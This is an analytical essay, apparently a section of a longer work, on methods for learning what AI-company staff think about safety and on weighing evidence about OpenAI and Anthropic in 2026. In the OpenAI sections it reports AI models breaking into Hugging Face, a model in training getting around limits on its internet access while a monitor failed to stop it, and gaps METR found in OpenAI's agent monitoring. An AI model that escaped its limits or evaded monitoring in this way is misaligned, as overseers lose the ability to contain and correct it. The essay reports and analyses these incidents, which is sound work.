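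Each claim has to be judged separately. Suppose the engineer, the teammate and the anonymous source also say that a manager ordered the team to skip the test. The contractor's logs can't confirm an order, so the engineer is the only known origin of this claim. The engineer's resentment therefore matters more, because nobody with a different motive can back up the story.

If all five add that the staff are afraid to object, that is a prevalence claim, and someone has to ask the staff.

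## Collecting answers from employees who have not spoken publicly

The most direct way to ask the staff is to draw names at random from a list of everyone who works there, so that chance decides whose opinion counts, rather than courage, anger or loyalty. Suppose a fifth of the invented company's 1,000 employees are critics. If a surveyor draws 100 names and everyone answers, critics will usually make up between 13% and 27% of the answers. Drawing only 100 names also leaves time to follow up with each person, which nobody could do with all 1,000.

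Outsiders rarely have a full list of a company's employees. Online profiles cover only some of them, so the company usually has to supply the names. Employees also have to believe that the company won't find out who said what.

### Following up a random few

Some of the people sampled won't answer. In 1946, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, published a remedy. Mailing a questionnaire was cheap, but many people ignored it, and sending an interviewer to everyone was too expensive. They proposed mailing the questionnaire first, then sending interviewers to a random subset of the people who hadn't replied. The subset's answers represent those of everyone who ignored the questionnaire.

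In the earlier staff survey, 600 of 1,000 employees answered and 25% of them said that safety loses out to the schedule. Suppose the surveyor picks 100 of the other 400 at random and pursues them until they all answer, and 40 say yes. The estimate for the whole staff is

0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 40% = 31%.

This estimate could be off by about 3 percentage points either way by chance, because 100 people represent 400. That range is still much narrower than the worst-case range of 15% to 55%.

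Persistently pursuing a small random sample works much better than sending everyone a reminder. If 100 of the 400 replied to a reminder, the other 300 answers would still be unknown, and the worst-case range would be 30 points wide. Suppose instead that the surveyor pursues 100 of the 400, picked at random, and gets answers from 80, of whom 32 say yes. Each person picked represents four employees, so the 20 who still refuse represent 80. The range is then 8 points wide, from 28% to 36%, before allowing for sampling error.

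### Who refuses to answer

How well follow-up works depends on why people didn't answer. Rogelberg, Conway and colleagues (2003), in *Profiling active and passive nonrespondents to an organizational survey*, studied 405 people whose attitudes they knew from a first survey, given in a setting where nearly everyone completes it. They also asked people there whether they would answer a future survey. Weeks later, they sent the same people a second survey that seemed unrelated.

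About 15% were active nonrespondents, who had said they wouldn't answer and didn't. They were less satisfied with the organization behind the survey than respondents were. Most nonrespondents were passive, which means they had intended to answer but forgot or never got round to it. Their attitudes resembled those of respondents. Rogelberg and colleagues concluded that nonresponse isn't a substantial problem for surveys of satisfaction.

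That conclusion may not carry over to an AI company. *Organizational survey response* (Spitzmüller and Glenn, 2006) points out that the study asked students about their university, and students don't risk their income by answering. An earlier study, *Employee attitude surveys* (Rogelberg, Luong and colleagues, 2000), surveyed 194 employees from many organizations. Those who said they would refuse a survey were more inclined to quit, less committed, and less satisfied with their supervisors and jobs. They also had a lower opinion of what their employers did with survey answers. But the study recorded what people said they would do, and many people who promise to answer a survey never do.

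Even a small group of refusers can distort a survey's result if their views are very different from other employees'. Suppose that 160 of the invented company's 400 nonrespondents refused, and 100 of them are critics. The other 240 forgot, and 60 of them, or 25%, are critics. In total, 160 of the 400 nonrespondents are critics, or 40%. If follow-up reaches only those who forgot, it will find 25%, the same share as in the original survey. The surveyor will then think the first result has been confirmed, although the true share across the company is 31%.

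Ordinary reminders are likely to cause this error, because they work best on people who meant to answer. Asking people why they refused may not help much either. Spitzmüller and Glenn warn that people tend to give the survey team polite excuses, such as a lack of time. In later research, people who had chosen not to answer a survey but replied to a follow-up email expressed anger at the organization behind it. If employees distrust their company, someone other than the company should follow up with them.

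An AI company that surveyed its recruits in their first week, as a cohort study requires, could also compare those who later respond to staff surveys with those who don't, as the 2003 study did. This requires linking each person's answers over time, so an outside body would have to hold the data.

Employees can also answer a survey but leave out the details that would identify them. *Attitudes of demographic item non‐respondents in employee surveys* found that people with low commitment, poor job satisfaction and negative views of leadership were more likely to withhold these details. The results for individual departments therefore tend to look better than they should. At an AI company, a critic on a small safety team might leave the "team" box blank, which would raise the team's published score.

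### Protecting individual answers

Persistence doesn't help if people are afraid to tell the truth. One remedy, suggested by the statistician Stanley Warner in 1965, is to use chance to make a recorded "yes" ambiguous. In one version, each respondent rolls a die in private, says "yes" on a 1 or a 2, and otherwise answers truthfully. The surveyor never sees the die, so they can't tell whether a "yes" came from the roll or was a truthful answer.

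But frightened people often break the rule. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) explains that respondents whose roll requires a "yes" may say "no" to be safe. The surveyor no longer knows how many false "yes" answers to subtract. If everyone does this, anyone who says "yes" stands out again.

Hard garbling takes the die out of the respondent's hands. The survey software records a known share, g, of "no" answers as "yes", and never changes a "yes". If y is the recorded share of "yes" answers, then

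true share = (y − g) / (1 − g).

Suppose g is 20% and the company's records show 32% "yes". The true share is (32 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 15%. Among 1,000 employees, 150 would answer "yes" and 850 would answer "no". The software would change 170 of the "no" answers to "yes", bringing the recorded "yes" total to 320, or 32%.

The protection is partial. A manager who got hold of the records would know that 150 of the 320 recorded "yes" answers were real, so the chance that a particular person on that list had complained would be 47%, compared with 15% for employees in general. Rarer complaints are better protected. If only 2% of the staff had said "yes", 9% of the recorded "yes" answers would be real.

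Randomly changing answers adds noise to the estimate, which matters most in small groups. In a team of 40 where 15% say "yes", giving each "no" an independent 20% chance of being recorded as "yes" would typically put the estimate off by about 7 percentage points. The software can reduce this to about 3 points by choosing eight of the 40 people in advance and recording "yes" for them whatever they say. Boudreau and colleagues used a version of this method, although it protects people slightly less than independent changes do if the data leak.

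### The experiment in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling at two plants of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer whose managers wanted to learn about harassment. They used staff lists to pick workers at random from each of 112 production teams, and interviewers phoned them outside working hours. They tried to recruit 3,578 workers and surveyed 2,245, or 63%. They couldn't reach most of the others, probably because the company had old phone numbers. Of the workers they reached, 96% agreed to take part.

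Boudreau and colleagues had interviewers ask workers whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They randomly assigned each worker either to be asked directly or to a group in which 20% of "no" answers were changed to "yes". Interviewers explained this rule to the second group and told them that at least one in every five answers would be recorded as "yes".

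| Type of harassment | Share reporting it when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The increases exclude the false "yes" answers. The relative increases look dramatic partly because the starting figures are tiny. In the comparison group of about 390 workers, 1.5% is six people and 1.8% is seven. The increases in percentage points are a better guide, though for physical and sexual harassment even those could plausibly be about 50% smaller or larger.

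Two other measures did not clearly help. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies to build trust before the sensitive questions. This may have made women more willing to report sexual harassment but men less willing, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor had no statistically clear effect either. There was some sign that both measures worked better with hard garbling.

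More reports don't necessarily mean more accurate ones, and the researchers had no independent record of harassment to compare them with. Boudreau and colleagues did rule out some other explanations for the increase. Nearly 9% of the workers in the garbling group misunderstood at least one of two test questions about the method, but reports still rose by 3.6 to 3.8 points when the researchers counted all those workers as having said "no". They also checked whether workers were making false reports to take a supervisor's job, and found that the effect was no more consistent among workers with enough schooling for promotion than among the rest.

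The researchers couldn't settle whether workers responded to the odds of a forced "yes" or only to the reassuring tone of the explanation. A later sensitive question, asked of everyone without garbling, drew similar answers from both groups, which suggests that the garbling script hadn't simply made people more trusting. The researchers proposed a further test with the same wording but only one forced "yes" in 100. If that worked as well, the reassurance would explain the effect.

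The experiment also gives a rare measure of how much a company's own reporting channels miss. Among workers who reported harassment when asked directly, the share who had also used an internal channel was 43% for threats, 52% for physical harassment and 68% for sexual harassment. Through those channels, the company would have learned of between a sixth and roughly a quarter of the harassment that the garbled survey estimated. It would have learned of threats against 3.7% of its workers, compared with 13.5% in the garbled survey. The figures were about 1% and 5.7% for physical harassment, and 1.9% and 7.7% for sexual harassment.

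Victims also tended to be isolated. In teams where one surveyed worker reported threats, the chance that a second did so was 17%, and for sexual harassment it was 8%. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a summary by the researchers, warns that a rule requiring several victims to come forward may miss most cases. The isolation is partly due to the sample, which included about seven workers per team, when the average team had 53. Even so, an employer who always waits for a second account may never get one, though two matching accounts are stronger evidence than one.

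An AI company could use the same method to ask whether a manager has pressed someone to shorten a required test. Engineers would probably understand the arithmetic better than the garment workers, who averaged under seven years of schooling, but they might also be quicker to suspect that the software keeps their original answers. The gain could be small for milder opinions. In Bangladesh, garbling had the smallest relative benefit for threats, which workers were already more willing to report.

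### Why a report can expose the person who made it

Protecting employees' answers is of little use if the company's response reveals who reported. Suppose only one employee sees a manager skip a required test, and the company investigates skipped tests only when someone reports them. The manager can threaten to end the employee's career if there is an investigation. The employee stays silent, no investigation follows, and the manager never has to carry out the threat.

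*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows that a company can weaken a manager's threats against employees who report by making its investigations reveal less about whether anyone reported. Suppose the company investigates 75% of the time after a report and 25% of the time without one, and the manager retaliates whenever there is an investigation. Reporting then raises an employee's chance of punishment by 50 percentage points, compared with 100 if the company investigated after every report and never otherwise. The manager must therefore threaten something twice as bad to have the same effect. When an employee keeps quiet, the manager would still have to carry out the threat a quarter of the time, and retaliation takes effort and can attract attention.

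This means the company investigates some honest managers. It can limit these investigations by leaving some reports uninvestigated. The employee's protection comes from the ratio of the two rates, which is three to one here. Rates of 30% and 10% keep that ratio with far fewer investigations.

The company should therefore first find a ratio at which people are willing to complain, then investigate more often while keeping that ratio fixed. As long as managers' conduct doesn't change, employees' messages depend only on the ratio. If complaints fall as the company moves from 30% and 10% to 75% and 25%, misconduct has probably fallen, because the danger of being identified has not risen. Chassang and Padró i Miquel use such comparisons to put limits on how much misconduct there is, even when some employees would make false reports and nobody can verify any of them. Without a fixed ratio, a fall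 in complaints could equally mean that managers had become better at frightening people.

The theory applies only if managers and employees know the policy and believe the company will stick to it. It also gives a second reason for an assessor to check randomly chosen launches. Random checks protect anyone who reports a launch, because a check no longer implies that somebody reported it.

### AIWI's survey of AI company staff

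An outside group without a staff list can only invite people to answer. In 2026 AIWI opened a survey to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. It developed the questions with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved them. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise and through which channels, what stops people from speaking up, and how companies evaluate the concerns they receive. The core survey takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten.

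AIWI says it doesn't record IP addresses or use cookies, and it recommends answering on a personal device. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. These protections make it hard to tell whether a respondent works at an AI company. AIWI plans to judge this from how people reached the survey, from questions about trivial details that only insiders should know, and from contradictory or suspicious patterns in the answers. A former employee or a well-informed friend could still pass these checks.

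The checks also seem to contradict AIWI's promise of "no metadata collection", since AIWI says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This may be only the time someone takes, but the most cautious employees, whose answers would be especially valuable, may stop when they notice the contradiction.

The larger problem is that respondents select themselves. AIWI campaigns for whistleblower protection, and The Information reported that AI companies' first reaction to its efforts was not entirely friendly. Contented employees may see no reason to help it, which would make fear and frustration look more common than they are. Frightened employees may also stay away, which would make them look less common. Because the survey is anonymous and has no list of invitees, AIWI can't follow up with people who didn't answer or calculate the response rate.

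AIWI has promised a report but doesn't appear to have published any results yet. The answers could be good evidence of the kinds of obstacle that exist. If several people independently describe the same broken reporting channel, for instance, someone can check it. But the answers won't show much about how common such obstacles are. Suppose 300 people answer and 200 of them fear retaliation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind alone have about 26,000 employees, according to LinkedIn, so the share who fear retaliation could be anywhere from under 1% to over 99%, depending on the people who didn't answer. AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies. This removes one motive for dishonest answers, but it also means the results won't show whether one company is worse than another.

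Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so the 82% would include someone who had once let an exaggerated sales claim pass for that reason. Whether the figure applies to AI workers in general depends on how the agency found its volunteers. An invitation to a survey about staying silent would appeal most to people who had stayed silent themselves.

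### Panels with access to staff and records

An outside panel can choose whom to question if the company or the law gives it access. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005, federal accident investigators urged BP to commission an independent review. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in January 2007. It sent a questionnaire to the workforce at all five of BP's American refineries, and several thousand people answered. The panel and its staff also interviewed hundreds of people and examined company records.

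The panel found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. It also found a much healthier safety culture at the Cherry Point refinery, in Washington State, than at Texas City or Toledo. Such comparisons can be sound even if workers everywhere flatter their employer a little, as long as they do so about equally. But if workers at the worst refinery are more afraid, they may flatter it more, which would make it look better than it is.

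Congress required the panel on Boeing in a law passed in 2020, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The panel's report, published in February 2024, drew on surveys, more than 250 interviews, visits to six company sites and over 4,000 pages of documents. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Some employees doubted they could use the reporting systems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganized the unit that certifies aircraft on the government's behalf, which made interference less likely, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide whom to lay off.

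The 250 interviews covered about one in 700 Boeing employees, so they can't give a reliable percentage for the whole company. They are better evidence for the finding about retaliation, which the panel could check against Boeing's own rules on pay and layoffs.

Panels avoid relying on volunteers, but other biases remain. The company may choose which documents the panel sees, prepare employees for their interviews or send a lawyer to sit in. Employees know that their managers will read the report. Panels also tend to start work after a disaster, when people may remember old worries as stronger than they were, and they can easily miss people who have left. A careful panel would itself draw names from the payroll, meet people away from the office and include former employees and contractors. It would also ask everyone it interviews whether anyone had talked to them about the interview beforehand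 and, if so, who.

Employees must also be able to talk to outsiders without risking their jobs. In September 2026, Sam Altman called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Later that month, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an outside evaluator or auditor. Two days later, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, who had been a contact for one of its evaluators, and two other safety researchers. The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. Whoever is right, an employee who hears about the firings could reasonably decide to tell the next evaluator as little as possible. A review of safety culture would need candid answers from far more people than METR's short technical visits did.

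Without a sampling plan, private interviews still draw on employees who choose to speak. For a report commissioned by the US government, the consultancy Gladstone AI privately collected concerns from employees of leading AI companies. One described a "lax approach to safety" at an unnamed company. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told TIME in 2024 that the project had become a clearing house for researchers who weren't convinced their organizations would avoid catastrophe. Those conversations could reveal things that nobody would say in public, but they couldn't show how many of the researchers' colleagues shared their doubts.

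### Sworn testimony

A court can compel testimony from people who would never talk to a reporter or a panel. A confidentiality agreement with an employer generally doesn't excuse them from testifying, and lying under oath is a crime. Who speaks in a lawsuit therefore depends largely on whom the lawyers choose to question rather than on who is willing to speak.

Suppose 50 employees know how the invented company prepares its launches. At trial, the plaintiff calls the three harshest critics, and the company calls its three strongest defenders. The jury hears three witnesses on each side whether the 50 include five critics or 45. Lawyers also rehearse their witnesses, ask only about what matters to the case, and often persuade the court to keep parts of the record secret.

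Sworn testimony can reveal where an employee's claims came from and whether the employee checked them, as it did in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, gave a deposition in October 2025 that later became public. The lawyers asked about a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, which Sutskever had written for board members before they removed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever testified that much of the evidence had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he hadn't checked some of the claims with the people they concerned.

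Sutskever and Murati therefore count as one source for those claims, rather than two separate ones. Few people volunteer such facts about their own accusations, and a hostile lawyer had to draw them out. But the case was about control, money and the company's mission, so it mainly involved founders, executives and directors. The lawyers had little reason to call the engineers who tested a particular model. Emails and memos disclosed in a lawsuit can be better evidence than the testimony, because people wrote them before they knew a court would read them.

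### Commitments that staff can annotate

Panels and lawsuits are slow, and they usually start after something has gone wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, suggested a continuous alternative in his 2018 blog post *Honest organizations*. A company would mark the public statements it especially stands behind. Employees could then anonymously add caveats or contradictions, which the public would see beside the statement. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Barnes recommended the idea for promises such as pausing development at a given capability level until certain protections are in place.

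A broken promise of this kind is an event claim, so one well-informed employee could expose it. Employees would also give up much less by adding a note than by resigning, so their silence would be more informative. If each of 50 witnesses to a broken promise independently had a 10% chance of adding a note, the chance that none did would be about 0.5%, compared with 36% in the earlier example, where each had a 2% chance of speaking publicly.

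These figures no longer hold if employees share a suspicion that the company can identify whoever writes a note. An outside organization could run the system and confirm that each writer is an employee without telling the company who it is. Even then, a note about a four-person meeting would narrow the possible writers to four, and the writer might have to make it too vague for readers to check. An employee with a grudge could also post something false. The company could respond publicly, but it might have to reveal confidential information to do so.

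The company would still choose which statements to open to comment. It could pick "we take safety seriously", which nobody can disprove, and leave out the number of days it gives its testers. Outsiders should look at which promises are missing and which have no notes. They couldn't tell from the number of notes how common a view is, because employees decide for themselves whether to write one. But the outside organization could investigate every note and a random selection of the promises without notes. An investigation would then not prove that someone had complained, and the public would learn how often promises without notes had been broken.

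## Applying the methods to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

No outside body appears to have questioned a random sample of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic and published the answers. Anyone judging the two companies in 2026 had to rely on employees who volunteered, employees whom OpenAI had fired, company statements and a few outside reviews. This evidence supports some claims well but leaves others unresolved, including almost everything about how many employees share a view.

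### Robinson's essay on OpenAI

David Robinson explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic in early October. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese summary of the essay. His essay criticized a system he had helped build, so it also reflected badly on his own work. He had also hired a public relations firm, as Bot Mutiny notes, though he wrote that he alone decided to speak out. A PR firm can help a claim reach more people, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment.

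Robinson mainly argues that OpenAI works by trial and error, looking for problems and repairing the ones it finds. He says this method "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the models become more capable. Readers can check the failures without trusting him. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its security, but it later reported that a model in training had got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down as it was designed to, 凤凰网 reports. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That month METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its agents internally.

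OpenAI had little to gain by embarrassing itself, so its admissions are better evidence of repeated failures than Robinson's essay is. They are weaker evidence that the failures are growing, because most of the 19 cases dated from May or June and the number a company finds depends on how hard it looks. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records, according to Bot Mutiny. A less thorough company could have had as many incidents and published none.

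Robinson's claim that OpenAI rushes is harder to check. He saw twelve launches up close, and wrote that he and his colleagues were too busy sprinting to consider big changes. Anonymous insiders seemed to support his claim in April 2025, when they said OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. But Robinson or a close colleague could have been one of them, so an outsider shouldn't count them as independent sources until a reporter confirms that they are.

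OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company does "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin reported that OpenAI had just shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's safety tests. This shows that OpenAI sometimes stops a launch, which Robinson hadn't denied, but it may not be evidence that the company is careful. Suppose a careful company has a 10% chance of getting an unsafe model that close to release, and would then shelve it 90% of the time. A careless company has a 30% chance of getting that far, and would shelve the model 30% of the time. The chance of seeing a shelved launch is 9% in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Other figures would favor one side or the other, and outsiders don't know the right ones.

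Robinson also wrote that in three and a half years he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. If 20 of 10,000 employees had such experience and he had met 500 employees more or less at random, there would be a 36% chance that he had met none of the 20. His remark is therefore consistent with a company that has a few such experts as well as one that has none. Someone could find out which by searching professional profiles. Even a company with none might have learned those industries' safety habits from books or consultants.

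Robinson quoted Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier, as evidence of the danger. Christiano had written that the rapid acceleration of AI creates a real near-term risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Robinson argues that if this is true, trial and error has to end, because there may be no second attempt. Christiano is a useful witness to the danger because he was serving on the board and had no resignation to justify. But his words are not evidence that OpenAI is careless, since someone could accept everything he wrote about the danger and still consider the company's precautions adequate.

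Many readers discussed Robinson's money instead. 凤凰网 collected comments from X and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One reader wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they held and how many they had sold. Some suspected that the essay was secret marketing for OpenAI's planned stock market listing. That might explain why someone would warn that AI is frighteningly powerful, but it doesn't explain well why they would tell investors that the company's culture is broken.

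Another commenter replied that in America people without money don't dare to speak, and that needing money to speak doesn't make what someone says false. If people without money do stay silent, the public would hear mostly from long-serving employees with valuable shares, who can remember how the company used to work but are a small and unusual part of its staff.

### Why OpenAI fired three researchers

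The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the firings on October 1. TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt all based their reports on the Journal's story, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). People the Journal didn't name alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organization, according to the Fox Business version, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Someone who read all five reports would therefore have had only one source for the allegation, the Journal. OpenAI confirmed the firings the same day but didn't disclose what information the three had mishandled.

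A week later the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Each gave a different account.

- Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.
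- Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. By his account, OpenAI said on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, had kept his managers informed and had never shared the company's intellectual property.
- Jasmine Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had received permission to use the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove her access when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

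OpenAI has not answered these accounts one by one. It said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once. Chan reports that it called this a "breach of trust".

The two sides agree on more than you would guess from the headlines. Wang admits opening the message. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the complaint. Korbak and Balesni gave the same account of their own cases. Because the company and the researchers have opposing interests on this question, their agreement makes us fairly confident that contact with outside safety groups contributed to the firings.

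They disagree about whether the three broke any rules, and about OpenAI's motive. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and believed that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. These disputes are separate, because someone can break a real rule and be fired for it only because the company finds them a nuisance. One way to judge the motive is to ask whether OpenAI would have fired people who did the same things but kept quiet about safety.

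The three employees OpenAI fired had all regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). This is only weak evidence that the stated reason was a pretext. If OpenAI wanted to punish outspoken staff, the chance that all three would be outspoken might be 95%. If it was only enforcing its rules, the chance might still be 50%, because the employees who handled sensitive information with outside evaluators were mostly safety researchers, and many safety researchers were posting warnings that autumn. The ratio of these chances is 1.9, which raises the probability of a pretext from 30% to 45%.

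A leak investigation could also explain the firings, though neither side has suggested this. The three wrote that they were not the source of a leak to The Information about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and that the article had undermined their own work. If OpenAI was looking for the leaker, it may have searched many people's messages and found small breaches by those with the most outside contacts and the most access. That would explain why it fired three people in one week for such different conduct, even if it had no plan to silence critics and none of the three had committed a serious offense.

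Internal records could settle much of this. Wang's requests to the IT department and Balesni's reports to his managers should have left a trace. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who broke the same rules. Suppose that 40 employees did so in the past year, ten of whom were outspoken about safety, and that the company fired three of the ten and none of the other 30. If it had picked three of the 40 at random, the chance that all three were outspoken would be about 1.2%. OpenAI could still reply that the three committed worse breaches, but it would have to explain why they were worse.

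OpenAI knows the details and has published none, so Milgrom's argument about silent sellers counts against it, but only slightly, because employers often avoid discussing dismissals for fear of lawsuits. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he wrote that the kind of information they had supposedly mishandled mattered a great deal.

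METR received Korbak's messages, so it could say whether they contained anything unusual, but it declined to comment to NPR. It needs OpenAI's cooperation for future work and may have promised confidentiality, so it would probably have declined whichever side was right.

### Whether OpenAI's remaining staff are afraid

There is much less evidence that the firings frightened the remaining staff. Wang wrote that people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumors meant to discredit the three, and that the message to them was "you could be next". She and her two colleagues made the claim together in one letter, a week after they could no longer observe the office themselves, so they count as one second-hand source.

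OpenAI's response is no better as evidence of what most employees feel. The company gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns" and strongly agreed with the three former employees' recommendations. OpenAI chose this memo from everything its staff had written that week, and research leaders are among those with the least reason to be afraid. From a letter by three former employees and a memo by one manager, we can't tell whether almost none or almost all of OpenAI's roughly 10,000 employees are afraid.

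The three didn't write like people who only wanted revenge. Korbak and colleagues wrote that until the firings, staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that they were immensely proud to have worked at OpenAI. Suppose that half of the people with an honest concern would include such praise, but only a tenth of those acting from a simple grudge would. The praise would then be five times as likely to come from someone with an honest concern as from someone with a grudge. The true ratio is probably lower because the praise also helps their defense. If OpenAI used to encourage contact with outside experts, what they did was normal at the time.

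Their praise is also a reason not to count them and Robinson as four people with the same complaint about OpenAI's culture. Robinson objected to haste and a lack of expertise in running dangerous systems. The three defended a culture of open argument that they thought the company was about to lose. Both could be right, because staff can argue freely at a company that rushes its launches. But Robinson's objection isn't evidence that open argument was at risk, and the three didn't allege that launches were rushed.

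Outsiders could roughly test the claim that employees are afraid to speak by listing the safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who posted about risks in September, then counting the same people's posts in November. If posts fell by half at OpenAI and hardly fell at Anthropic, fear would be a likely reason, although OpenAI's lawyers might have told people to post less. The three also asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Written rules would help whichever side is right about the firings, because employees would no longer have to guess what they could be fired for.

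| Claim about OpenAI | Independent routes | Likely selection | Outside check | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its safeguards failed repeatedly | OpenAI's disclosures; METR | OpenAI publishes only what it finds | Organizations that its agents affected | High |
| It rushes its launches | Robinson; perhaps the anonymous insiders of 2025 | Critics with long service | The shelved launch, which could fit either view | Moderate for launches Robinson saw, low for the rest |
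| Contact with outside groups contributed to the firings | Korbak; Balesni; OpenAI's remark to NPR | Small, since both sides say it | METR, which won't comment | High |
| The firings were punishment for safety work | The three, each about their own case | All have a reputation to defend | None public | Unsettled |
| Colleagues are afraid to speak | One joint letter | Former staff on one side, a memo the company chose on the other | None so far | Low either way |

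### Anthropic's critics from inside

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his announcement. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He was well placed to hear how researchers talk, but not necessarily to see how either company decides whether a model is safe to release.

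Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". This is a judgment, and he reported no skipped test or overruled objection that a document could confirm. He was more specific about what people believe, saying that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Nobody can check conversations with unnamed people, but some leaders express the same fear openly. According to Fortune (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said that racing toward AI that builds better versions of itself was risky, and he favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Because an executive with a company to promote has different motives from someone who has just resigned, Pachocki's remarks make it more believable that such fears are sincere. They also weaken the claim that leaders hide them.

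Coxon also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but thought no one else would act responsibly. Hardly anyone else could judge both companies from the inside by the same standard. His view of OpenAI matches what leogao said while working there, although both worry about AI more than most people do and may find ordinary colleagues complacent. The main weakness of the comparison is that Coxon was at OpenAI first. By September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, employees everywhere had more reason to take the danger seriously, so some of the difference he noticed may be due to when he worked at each company.

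Shaya Zarkesh's letter contains a similar criticism. Zarkesh credited colleagues at Anthropic with sincerity but faulted the company's belief that it must lead. Someone with a grudge would be less likely to vouch for former colleagues. Zarkesh and Coxon may have influenced each other, but this matters little because Anthropic publicly states much the same belief, and readers can confirm that without trusting any insider. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave that position to others. This is close to saying it must be first, though not quite the same.

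The dispute is over whether the belief is correct, which depends on what OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies would do if Anthropic slowed down. Anthropic's employees have no special knowledge of that, and the sincerity Zarkesh described doesn't show that they are right. A reader of Kovarik's essay suggested that staff who sincerely expect a less careful rival to take the lead may accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

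Another Anthropic resignation, that of Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research team until February, is harder to use. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Sharma's job was more relevant than Coxon's, and he might have seen a great deal, but he gave no specific reason for leaving, so there is no event to check.

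Departing researchers who share a conclusion did not all reach it independently. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, describes Coxon's worries as echoing ones that people inside and outside the industry had already raised. AI researchers read the same essays and often know one another. When several of them call the race reckless, their agreement partly reflects a shared argument, which has to be judged on its merits.

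### METR's view of Anthropic's risk report

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which it published in November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

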